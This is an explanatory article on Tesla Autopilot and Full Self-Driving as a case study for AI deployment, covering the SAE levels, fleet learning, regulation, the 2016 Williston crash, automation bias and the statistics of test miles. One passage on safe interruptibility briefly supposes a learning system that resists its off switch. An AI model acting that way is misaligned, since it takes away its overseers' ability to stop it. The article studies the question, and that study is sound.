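# Tesla Autopilot as a case study in debates about deploying AI

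## What Tesla released, and who regulates it

Tesla Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that the American electric-car maker Tesla switched on in October 2015. It steers the car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. Tesla later added a more capable package, Full Self-Driving (FSD), but the version sold to owners still requires an attentive driver. The company released both unfinished and has improved them with data from customers' cars. Writers on AI safety and policy now use this record as evidence about how companies should release other AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots. They usually assume the reader knows how Tesla's software learns and what American regulators can do about it.

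### The levels of driving automation

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, first issued the scale in 2014 as J3016.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives, and supervises constantly |
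| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions, for example within a service area | Rides |
| 5 | Drives on all roads in all conditions | Rides |

The boundary that matters for Tesla is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the standard, calls it the "key distinction" because at Level 2 the human still performs part of the driving task. The software can steer and brake, but the person must watch the road and react to whatever the software misses, which is also driving. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a coalition of driverless-car companies, nonprofits and academics, reproduces SAE's plain wording for Levels 0 to 2: you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". From Level 3 upwards, you are not driving while the feature is engaged, even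 if you are in the driver's seat.

The levels are technical descriptions, not rules of law, and Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* cautions that "driving" may have a broader meaning in law. They acquire legal force because traffic law places duties on the driver, and a Level 2 feature leaves the human in that role. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) states in its headline that those owners are still legally in control. A level describes how a system divides the work between software and person, not how well the software drives, so a Level 2 system that goes a thousand miles without a mistake is still Level 2. Levels also apply to features rather than vehicles, so the same model of car can run a Level 2 feature for its owner and a driverless one in a taxi service.

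### From Autopilot to the Cybercab

Tesla began fitting cars with the camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors for Autopilot in October 2014. A year later, it sent the software wirelessly to cars already on the road, allowing them to steer and change lanes on highways. According to *These are Tesla's new autopilot features* (Fehrenbacher, 2015), Tesla had by then shipped about 60,000 cars with the hardware, and owners without an earlier options package could unlock the features for $2,500. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the software a "beta", meaning a version still being tested, and urged "great caution". Tesla's launch text, reprinted in CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla's Autopilot mode is here*, described the driver as "still responsible for, and ultimately in control of, the car".

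On 19 October 2016, five months after a fatal crash in Florida with Autopilot engaged, Tesla announced that every car it made now had "full self-driving hardware" (company statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet*, 2016). It began selling Full Self-Driving (FSD) as an option the same year. *All Tesla cars in production to now have full self-driving hardware* (Burgess, 2016) reported that the software to use that hardware was not due until 2017, so early buyers were paying for a capability that Tesla expected to deliver later.

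FSD did not reach city streets until October 2020, and then only for a small group of owners whom Musk described as "expert and careful drivers". According to Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech*, the public beta added left and right turns in traffic, lane changes off the highway and steering around other vehicles. The option cost $8,000, and Musk announced a rise to $10,000 that week. Safety advocates objected to testing on public roads with untrained customers. Tesla warned those customers on screen that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

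Tesla opened a taxi service, Robotaxi, in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. The first riders were invited guests, mostly influencers and Tesla supporters, who paid $4.20 for short trips within part of the city. A Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat throughout, but Fortune (2025) could not determine what control, if any, the employee had over the car. By September 2026 Tesla had expanded the service to five more cities in Texas and Florida. On 3 September it added the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or brake pedal, and sent dozens of them onto Austin's streets (Condon, 2026, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*).

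Owners' cars still cannot drive unsupervised. In 2015 Musk thought full autonomy might be about three years away. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that as of October 2026 the target was the second quarter of 2027, and only for owners who add their cars to the taxi fleet.

### How the fleet trains the software

Tesla improves its driving software through fleet learning. Cars record what their sensors pick up as customers drive, and they upload some of it. Engineers select and label the useful scenes, retrain the software on them in a data centre, test the result, and send the new version to the fleet. The cars then continue recording with the new software. *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) quotes Musk telling reporters at the 2015 launch, "When one car learns something, they all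 learn it." This is a little misleading, because no car learns anything by itself.

In May 2016 Sterling Anderson, who then ran the Autopilot programme, said that cars with Autopilot sensors had covered about 780 million miles since October 2014, about 100 million of them with Autopilot engaged (Vanian, 2016, *How Tesla Is Rolling Out Self-Driving Cars*). Tesla could also collect data from the remaining miles, which people drove themselves.

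A big fleet is valuable mainly because it encounters rare events often enough for engineers to collect them. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips for Tesla's training computer, described a data set of roughly one million ten-second clips, totalling 1.5 petabytes, that engineers had built from difficult scenes and cases the software had got wrong. The clips come to about 2,800 hours of footage, a small fraction of what the fleet had driven. Dynamically Typed, a newsletter that summarised a talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, adds that the data set contained six billion labelled objects and went through seven rounds of this process before the first release of the system trained on it.

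Tesla uses what it calls shadow mode to find software errors without causing crashes. New software runs in the car and computes what it would do, but it isn't connected to the steering or the brakes. If the driver slows for a cyclist and the new software would have carried on, the car can log the difference, and engineers can check whether the driver or the software was right.

Tesla's fullest public statements on shadow mode are in its letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In the letter for 2017, quoted in Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla wrote that shadow-mode features "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls", and that it compared them with the existing Autopilot and with how people drive. In the letter for 2019, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla reports fully autonomous miles for first time in years*, Tesla placed shadow mode after simulation,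 track testing and hazard analysis, and before release to customers. It also wrote that "virtually all customers" had consented to running developmental software this way. Tesla wrote these descriptions partly to explain to a regulator why it had so few test miles to report.

Because a human steers the car in shadow mode, the software is never tested in the situations that its own choices would have produced. If it would have drifted towards the kerb, nobody learns whether it would have recovered. Shadow mode also provides no evidence about how drivers behave when they are supposed to be supervising the software, which can only be observed by letting it drive.

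### Who oversees the cars

No federal agency has to approve the safety of a new car model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards, and each carmaker declares that its own vehicles meet them, an arrangement known as self-certification. NHTSA can check these certifications but, as Condon notes, it investigates only those it believes might break the rules. It opened such an audit of the Cybercab the day after the launch. Many of the standards concern physical equipment, and the ones NHTSA is now rewriting for driverless cars include rules on brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors. Tesla can send new driving software to its whole fleet without asking the agency first.

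NHTSA's powers apply mainly after cars are sold, when it can demand information, investigate suspected defects and compel a recall. A 2021 standing order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had found numerous crash reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. Recalls have also changed, because some no longer require a visit to a workshop. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts how NHTSA examined nearly a thousand crashes, after which Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023. The remedy was an over-the-air update that added more alerts and checks on the driver. By April 2024 NHTSA had opened a new investigation that also covered the update.

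The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a separate agency that investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot order carmakers or other agencies to adopt its recommendations. In February 2020 it blamed a fatal crash in California on both Autopilot and the driver's overreliance on it.

States license drivers, register cars, and decide whether a vehicle may use their roads with nobody at the wheel. Their rules vary a good deal. Texas enacted new rules for driverless operation on 20 June 2025, two days before Tesla's first taxi rides, but the rules took effect only on 1 September. According to Smart Cities Dive, some state lawmakers asked Tesla to wait until then. Tesla went ahead with its employees on board. California has had testing rules for much longer, and the SAE levels became the subject of a legal dispute there.

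### California and the Level 2 question

A company that tests autonomous vehicles on California's roads must enter the DMV's testing programme and report to the DMV every year. The California Code of Regulations requires the company to report each disengagement, which is when the automation stops driving and a person takes over. The company must state where each one happened, what caused it and who initiated it, and must give each vehicle's test miles by month. For 2019 Tesla reported 12.2 miles, all from one demonstration run near its headquarters. These rules do not cover driver assistance. When Tesla released the FSD beta, it told the DMV that FSD was a Level 2 driver-assistance feature. Under that classification, the miles its customers drove with the beta did not count as autonomous testing.

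The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021) that they should have counted. Smith separates a system's functional level, which is what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. He agreed with Tesla that FSD was functionally driver assistance, but he took the name as a sign that Tesla was aiming for an automated driving system, and "beta" as a sign that the work was unfinished. California's law covers technology with the capability to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Smith reasoned that a prototype may have that capability without yet being able to use it safely, which is why the law requires a test driver. Tesla told its beta customers to do much the same job, and the statute allows manufacturers to designate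 people who aren't employees as test drivers.

There is a good case for Smith's reading. If a watchful human were enough to make a system Level 2, the rules on testing with a driver would cover almost no prototypes. SAE has since added language to J3016 against classifying a feature as driver assistance merely because its road tests need supervision, although the edition cited in California's regulations lacked it. A DMV memo, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021), also records that Tesla could not say whether it would reach Level 5 by the end of that year, so Level 5 was evidently the company's goal.

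A carmaker's aspirations make an awkward legal test. Tesla presented even the 2015 Autopilot as a step towards self-driving, but in 2016 Smith had thought it less clearly covered than Uber's test cars, partly because Tesla's customers were driving to get somewhere. A carmaker that gave the same software a more modest name might have no obligations to the state. Smith conceded that the line between testing and deployment was unclear and that over-the-air updates were blurring it further.

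The DMV told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering its position. Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022) reported that if the state deemed the cars autonomous, Tesla would have to disclose every crash on public roads, including those under manual control, and the reports would be public. Almost four years later, the department still described FSD as driver assistance. Its ruling on the product names, California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), held that the cars "cannot now" operate as autonomous vehicles. The classification that had kept FSD out of the testing programme also helped make its name unlawful as advertising.

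People who study other kinds of AI cite Tesla because it was early in selling the public a system that learned from data and still made mistakes. Tesla relied on users to catch the errors and on regulators who mostly act after release. Developers of language models now work in a broadly similar way. Serious car crashes are also better documented than most chatbot failures, because each has a date, a place and often an official investigation.

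## The 2016 Florida crash: human supervision and misleading names

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged drove under the trailer of a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. It was the first fatal crash in the United States involving Autopilot. Writers on AI safety still discuss it because the driver was supposed to supervise the software but did little supervising, according to the car's records.

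### What the investigators found

The truck, heading west on a divided four-lane highway, turned left across the eastbound lanes, where the Tesla was approaching at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the weather was clear and the drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. Neither braked or steered to avoid the crash. The Tesla driver's last recorded input came 1 minute 51 seconds before impact, when he raised the cruising speed to 74 mph.

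Autopilot did not slow the car either, and no collision warning sounded. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify traffic crossing the car's path. This was a more basic problem than the one commonly cited, that the software could not tell the white trailer from the bright sky. The emergency braking was built to detect vehicles ahead in the same lane, and it would react to an object it could not classify only if both the camera and the radar detected it. Other carmakers' systems had the same gap. NHTSA tested a Mercedes alongside the Tesla, and neither responded effectively to crossing vehicles. The agency closed its inquiry in January 2017 after finding no defect in the design of Tesla's crash-avoidance systems (NHTSA, *Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017).

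That left the driver as the only safeguard. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The car displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. He always responded before the second, louder chime, so he was complying by the software's measure, and Autopilot never reached the stage at which it would have slowed the car to a stop.

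The software measured the turning force on the steering wheel, and the weight of a hand was enough to register. The NTSB called this a poor substitute for measuring attention, because driving is mainly a visual task and a person can touch the wheel without looking at the road. The warnings were also slow. Above 45 mph, the first came after one to five minutes, whereas a United Nations regulation then about to take effect would require one after 15 seconds. Cadillac was introducing a system with a camera that tracked the driver's head.

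Tesla's manual told owners to use the steering feature only on roads with entry and exit ramps. The highway near Williston had ordinary junctions, and a truck was turning across it at one of them. Autopilot had map data on the type of road and could have used it to prevent drivers from engaging the system there, but it treated the highway as suitable and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph.

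The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. It recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged. Tesla had already shortened the warning intervals in September 2016 and added a lockout for drivers who triggered three warnings, but Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings.

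### An off switch that nobody used

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) uses the crash to criticise the vocabulary of technical AI safety. It takes its categories from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which classified accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. One category is safe exploration, which means limiting the harm a system does while it learns. Raji and Dobbe put Tesla in this category because it trained its software on data from customers' cars on public roads. They argue that such a product was bound to fail sometimes, so the important question is why the safety measures failed too.

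The main safety measure was the driver's ability to take over at any moment. Raji and Dobbe connect this with safe interruptibility, a property that Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined for learning agents in 2016. Roughly, people can interrupt a safely interruptible agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. Touching the brake would have disengaged Autopilot, but the driver was not ready to intervene.

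The crash doesn't refute the technical work. Orseau and Armstrong asked whether a machine might learn to resist its off switch, which is not what happened in the crash. But the crash does show that even if their problem were solved, people could still fail to notice when to use the switch. Research on safe exploration applies less well to this case, because the Williston car was running released software, not trying out actions to learn from the results.

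Raji and Dobbe also describe the driver as "bewildered and terrified" and therefore unprepared to act, but the NTSB found no indication that he was aware of the truck. The difference affects the remedy, because an earlier alarm or simpler controls might help a driver who freezes, while a driver who has stopped watching needs something that keeps him watching.

Their second case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its operator was a paid employee who kept looking at a phone, and Uber's managers could have reviewed operators' behaviour but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe conclude that in both crashes people's engagement with the safety feature mattered more than how the feature worked technically. This is persuasive for Uber, but it separates engagement from engineering too sharply for Tesla, because sensing attention through the steering wheel and leaving Autopilot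 available on unsuitable roads were both engineering decisions.

### Automation bias

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treat the crash as a case of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system and stop checking it. They distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's wrong instructions. The Williston crash involved an error of omission. They conclude more generally that a "human in the loop", a person who can oversee and correct the system, cannot prevent all accidents.

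The study also supports this with military cases. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews killed three friendly airmen after the system misidentified their aircraft, and a human had confirmed the engagement in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents. The opposite mistake occurred in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that their own system had correctly identified as civilian.

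Kahn and colleagues list Tesla among errors that arise from the user, and they recommend qualification standards to ensure that users understand the system. Better understanding would probably help some drivers, but one of their own anecdotes suggests its limits. Weeks before the Williston crash, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot and reported that he had missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He added that this was not a recommended use, so ignorance of the rules cannot explain his behaviour. Kahn and colleagues also write that the Williston driver was watching a film, which the NTSB did not establish. Its investigators found no evidence that any of his devices was in use, although damage made the results for his phone and one laptop inconclusive, and they could not determine why he was inattentive.

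A single crash shows that supervision sometimes fails, but it is much harder to tell how often. NHTSA examined nearly 1,000 crashes and, as Kahn and colleagues report, found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. These counts don't give a failure rate because they leave out the miles people drove with Autopilot and the errors that attentive drivers corrected. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report miles driven with automation, partly because nobody could work out the safety effects without those figures.

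### The recall and its remedy

Tesla's December 2023 recall update made the alerts more prominent and could suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA opened its follow-up inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after identifying 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

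In early tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars as remedied, almost 99%, but this figure measures how many cars received the update, not how it affected their drivers. CBT News reported that Autopilot was still under investigation when NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into 2.9 million cars with FSD in October 2025.

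Any such update may be limited in what it can achieve. The engineering professor Missy Cummings told Fortune (2024) that once a car takes over the steering, the driver's brain has little left to do. A driver can keep their eyes on the road while thinking about something else. If Cummings is right, the driver-facing cameras that improve on Tesla's steering-wheel sensor would detect drivers who look away but not those who daydream.

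### Extending the lesson to AI agents

In *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (March 2025), Tallam applies the Tesla record to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Tallam pairs Autopilot with the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software as cases of "partial autonomy" and draws three lessons from Tesla: learned perception is fragile in varied conditions, designers must settle when and how people override a system, and autonomy in complex settings requires an awareness of context that machines lack.

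The argument for the second lesson begins well. Drivers treated an assistant as if it were autonomous, and this problem comes from human attention, so it could plausibly recur wherever people watch a system that is usually right. Much of the rest is assertion. Tallam writes that drivers in several fatal crashes tried to override Autopilot too late, but describes none of those crashes, and the driver at Williston did not try. Tallam also calls it "goal misgeneralization" when Autopilot mistakes a highway divider for an open lane. That term refers to a system that competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting, but the car may simply have misperceived the divider. Finally, Tallam extends these lessons to agents in general without comparing the two kinds of system. Such a comparison would need to consider, among other things, that software can wait for approval before it deletes a file,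 while a car at 74 mph cannot wait for a distracted driver.

### The names

NTSB member Christopher Hart added a statement to the board's findings on the Williston crash, and the board's chairman joined it. Hart pointed out that airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is flying, but wrote that members of the public may conclude from the word "autopilot" that they don't need to pay attention. His argument is about how people in general are likely to understand the name, and there is no evidence of what it led this particular driver to believe. The board's formal findings do not list the name as a cause.

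The objection to "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) is stronger, because the name is literally false. Smith, the law scholar who wanted California to apply its testing rules to FSD, argues that "self-driving" has a settled meaning, which is that the car drives without a person supervising it. Any warning Tesla puts beside the name therefore has to contradict it. After a few weeks of smooth driving, an owner who has read both will be more inclined to believe the name.

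In 2022, California's DMV brought a case against Tesla over its advertising. In December 2025 it ruled that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. It could have imposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, but gave the company time to comply. Tesla had by then renamed the more capable package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a change Newsday also notes. It then dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing in California, and in February 2026, more than eight years after Hart's statement, the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licence.

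### Predictions and the march of nines

Elon Musk's forecasts raised expectations in much the same way as the names, and they came with dates.

| Date of forecast | What Musk predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Full autonomy in about three years | In 2018 Autopilot still needed constant supervision |
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the demonstration drive |
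| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's first paid taxi rides came in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| December 2020 | Level 5 in 2021 | FSD remained at Level 2 |

Tesla was selling FSD to customers throughout this period, while its chief executive forecast that the need for supervision would soon end. Such optimism is normal in a chief executive, and the missed dates do not prove bad faith, but Tesla was less confident about Level 5 when it spoke to the DMV in 2021.

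Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI team until 2022, offered an explanation for such errors in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described progress in self-driving as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% the third, and each nine takes roughly as much work as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9% cuts failures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

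A demonstration of ten perfect trips can barely distinguish a car that fails on 1 trip in 100 from one that fails on 1 trip in 1,000. If each trip is independent of the others, the first car will complete ten trips without a failure about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), and the second will do so about 99% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 consecutive trips without a failure, on routes it had not picked for the purpose.

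Greater reliability also makes supervision harder. An owner who takes two trips a day would see the first car fail about every seven weeks and the second about every sixteen months. By then the second owner has had more than a year of experience suggesting there is no need to watch. If the first owner catches nine failures out of ten and the second catches none, both cars have one uncaught failure in every 1,000 trips, and the tenfold improvement in the software has not made the second car safer. Real drivers are unlikely to be at either extreme, but a company cannot assume that supervision will stay constant while the software improves.

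### "The driver was warned"

The usual reply is that Tesla told drivers what to do and that they are responsible if they don't do it. This reply has some merit. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the person behind the wheel is responsible for driving, and Tesla's manual stated that hands must stay on the wheel at all times. The man who died at Williston had eight speeding violations in about five years, and he had set the car to exceed the speed limit. The NTSB concluded that he either did not know or did not follow the guidance, and it included his inattention in the probable cause.

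The same findings show why the warnings were a weak safeguard. The manual's ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings, and Hart doubted that many owners read them. The driver did respond to the dashboard alerts, but they required only a hand on the wheel, which the driver provided without watching the road. The NTSB also cited research going back to 1993 which found that people are poor at monitoring automation, so psychologists had long known that a company could not rely on constant human vigilance.

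The driver and the design can both be at fault. The NTSB blamed both, although it does not assign legal fault, and in 2025 a Florida jury divided responsibility between the driver and Tesla for a later Autopilot crash. Blaming the driver works best as an answer to who should have been watching the road. It is a much weaker defence of the product, because Tesla could foresee that some drivers would stop watching and had the means to make this less likely. Tesla came close to accepting this point in its 2023 recall filing, where, as quoted by NHTSA, it conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

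## The 2020 public beta: learning from customers' cars, and the comparison with language models

Tesla released the FSD beta to a small group of owners in October 2020. Musk promised an "extremely slow and cautious" rollout, but according to Axios he also planned a wide release by the end of the year. These plans were hard to reconcile, because a company that widens access only when the evidence supports it cannot know the date in advance. In on-screen warnings, Tesla told owners to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately at blind corners and junctions. Some owners soon posted videos that showed them taking their hands off the wheel at times. NHTSA said that Tesla had briefed it on the feature, that it considered the feature an expansion of existing driver assistance, and that it would monitor the technology closely.

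### Bystanders and consent

The driver who died at Williston had chosen to use Autopilot, but people walking or driving near a car with the FSD beta had made no such choice. PAVE, whose members include driverless-car companies, said that "using untrained consumers to validate beta-level software on public roads is dangerous". In Consumer Reports' *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*, Bryan Reimer, who studies vehicle automation at MIT, argued that drivers may know something of the risk they are taking, but other road users don't know that a test vehicle is near them and "have not consented to take on this risk". The article was about a later version, beta 9, and owners' videos of that version showed cars missing turns, scraping bushes and heading towards parked cars.

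Three of Tesla's competitors, Argo AI, Cruise and Waymo, told Consumer Reports that they tested on private tracks, with trained safety drivers, or both. Trained drivers probably reduce the risk, although Uber's safety driver did not prevent the death in Tempe. But pedestrians have no more say over a Waymo test car than over a Tesla. Taken literally, the objection that bystanders have not consented would rule out all testing on public roads, and learner drivers too. A more defensible version is that someone accountable to the public should decide how much extra risk bystanders bear, and on what conditions. California's testing programme works roughly this way, but it did not cover the beta.

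In *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Bauranov (2026), a consultant and former aviation-safety researcher, cites research from the 1960s and 1980s which found that people tolerate voluntary risks at roughly 1,000 times the rate of involuntary ones. Bauranov applies this to robotaxi passengers, who have no control over the car. The finding applies even better to pedestrians, because passengers at least chose to ride.

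### The cost of waiting

The best argument for early release is that delay also kills people. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, published by the policy institute RAND in 2017, summarises a study in which RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve until they are about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every scenario. New kinds of car take decades to become common, and Kalra and Groves assumed that the software improves faster when more cars are using it.

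This argument is strong against a demand for perfection, but it gives the 2020 beta much less support. Kalra and Groves started with cars that were already safer than people and drove themselves. Nobody had shown that the FSD beta was safer than people, and it could not drive without a supervisor. Their two scenarios are also twenty years apart, which is a much bigger choice than whether to spend another six months testing with employees. Kalra thought the right threshold was "probably somewhere in between", because a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. (Kalra's spouse had co-founded a driverless-car company, as RAND disclosed.)

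Musk had made a cruder version of the argument in an email to a journalist, writing that universal use of Autopilot would have saved about half a million of the more than one million people killed on the world's roads each year. That assumes Autopilot would halve the death rate, which is the point in dispute. Stilgoe (2018), in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, replied that even a lower average death rate would not settle the matter, because new technologies distribute their risks and benefits unevenly and Autopilot would never be universally available. People still argue from lives lost. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames people's inflated opinion of their own driving for slowing the adoption of cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

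Another argument for release is that developers meet rare situations only on real roads. *Driving to Safety*, an earlier RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), called extensive public-road testing "essential". Engineers can test an airbag in a laboratory because they know the conditions in which it must work, but they cannot list everything a car might encounter. Karpathy made a similar point about AI products generally, saying that real-world use exposes particular behaviours that need patching (in the October 2025 interview quoted by strangecosmos in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*).

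That is a good reason to test on public roads, but it does not explain why customers should do the testing. Shadow mode cannot test the software's own choices, so the software eventually has to drive, but trained employees could supervise it. Customers' main advantage is that they drive far more miles.

### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety. In 2013 Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A car that matched this rate would have a probability R = 1 − 0.0000000109 of getting through any one mile without a death, and a probability of Rⁿ of getting through n miles. To claim with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than human drivers, a company needs a death-free run so long that a car at the human rate would manage it only 5% of the time. Setting Rⁿ = 0.05 gives:

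n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. If 200,000 customers each drove 10,000 miles a year, they would drive 2 billion miles a year between them and cover it in about 50 days. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to answer harder questions. The last column of the table applies their figures to this hypothetical customer fleet, which is not in their report.

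| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | 100 test cars | Customer fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no worse than that of human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years | 50 days |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 4.4 years |
| The death rate is lower than that of human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11.3 billion | 518 years | 5.7 years |

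A car exactly as safe as a human driver would pass the death-free test only 5% of the time, and even a car twice as safe would pass only about 22% of the time. The last test in the table allows for deaths, but a car that was 20% safer would be involved in about 99 of them over the 11.3 billion miles, compared with about 124 for human drivers. A regulator who demanded this proof before release would be asking for evidence that only a widely released car could provide. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their cars are safe through test driving alone. They recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

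Waymo's record shows how slowly evidence about deaths accumulates. Bauranov reports that its cars had driven 200 million miles with two deaths by February 2026, and calls this a somewhat better rate than that of human drivers. But with so few deaths, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.6 deaths per 100 million miles, and the human rate is well inside it. Injuries are much more common, so a change in their rate can be detected over fewer miles. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in reported injuries.

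Tesla's customers could reach these mileages quickly, but supervised miles measure the driver and the software together. If unsupervised software would cause one death every million miles, and drivers caught 99 of every 100 such errors, the cars would record one death per 100 million miles, slightly better than the human rate. Without the drivers, the same software would be about 92 times as deadly as a human driver.

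Developers can partly get around this. Kalra and Paddock describe how companies study each case in which a test driver took over and work out what the car would have done otherwise. This produces useful evidence about the software itself, provided the company records the interventions and outsiders can check the analysis. Tesla did not have to report its customers' interventions to California. The 275 million miles must also all test the same product. If Tesla changes the software substantially during the 50 days, the earlier miles are weaker evidence about the new version.

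### Who learns from a crash?

Tesla's fleet learning improves Tesla's cars. Stilgoe calls this kind of arrangement a "privatization of learning", in which companies train proprietary software on proprietary data while the public shares the risk. Tesla helped the NTSB extract data from the Williston car, but Stilgoe objected to relying on a company's goodwill. Even with that help, investigators established that the car had not detected the truck but could not determine why. NTSB staff argued that manufacturers should share such data so that each would not have to learn the same lessons independently.

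Bauranov describes two crashes in which software kept a car moving after a collision when it should have stopped. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Eight months later, a Waymo car struck a metal barrier, also tried to pull over, and pushed the barrier along the sides of five parked vehicles.

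Aviation handles such failures differently. In 2009, an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic, partly because ice had disabled its speed sensors. Airbus then replaced the sensors on its other A330s and A340s, rival manufacturers tested theirs, and authorities required airline pilots around the world to take new training. Bauranov wants NHTSA to have similar powers over driverless cars. When one company's car showed a dangerous behaviour, every other operator would have to test for it and fix it by a deadline. Companies would also report near-misses, and independent experts would analyse serious incidents in public. Tesla's incident summaries in NHTSA's database are currently redacted.

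One objection is that companies run different software, so one company's repair may be useless to another. Bauranov answers that a directive would specify the unsafe behaviour and leave each company to find its own fix, which seems right for crashes. Stilgoe goes further and asks why companies cannot learn from one another's data more generally. That is harder to defend, because a company that had to give its training data to competitors would have less reason to collect it.

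### How quickly the loop can grow

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use self-driving cars to argue that AI will change the economy slowly. They compare the cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better software. They say this has taken more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because safety limited how much developers could expand each round over the last.

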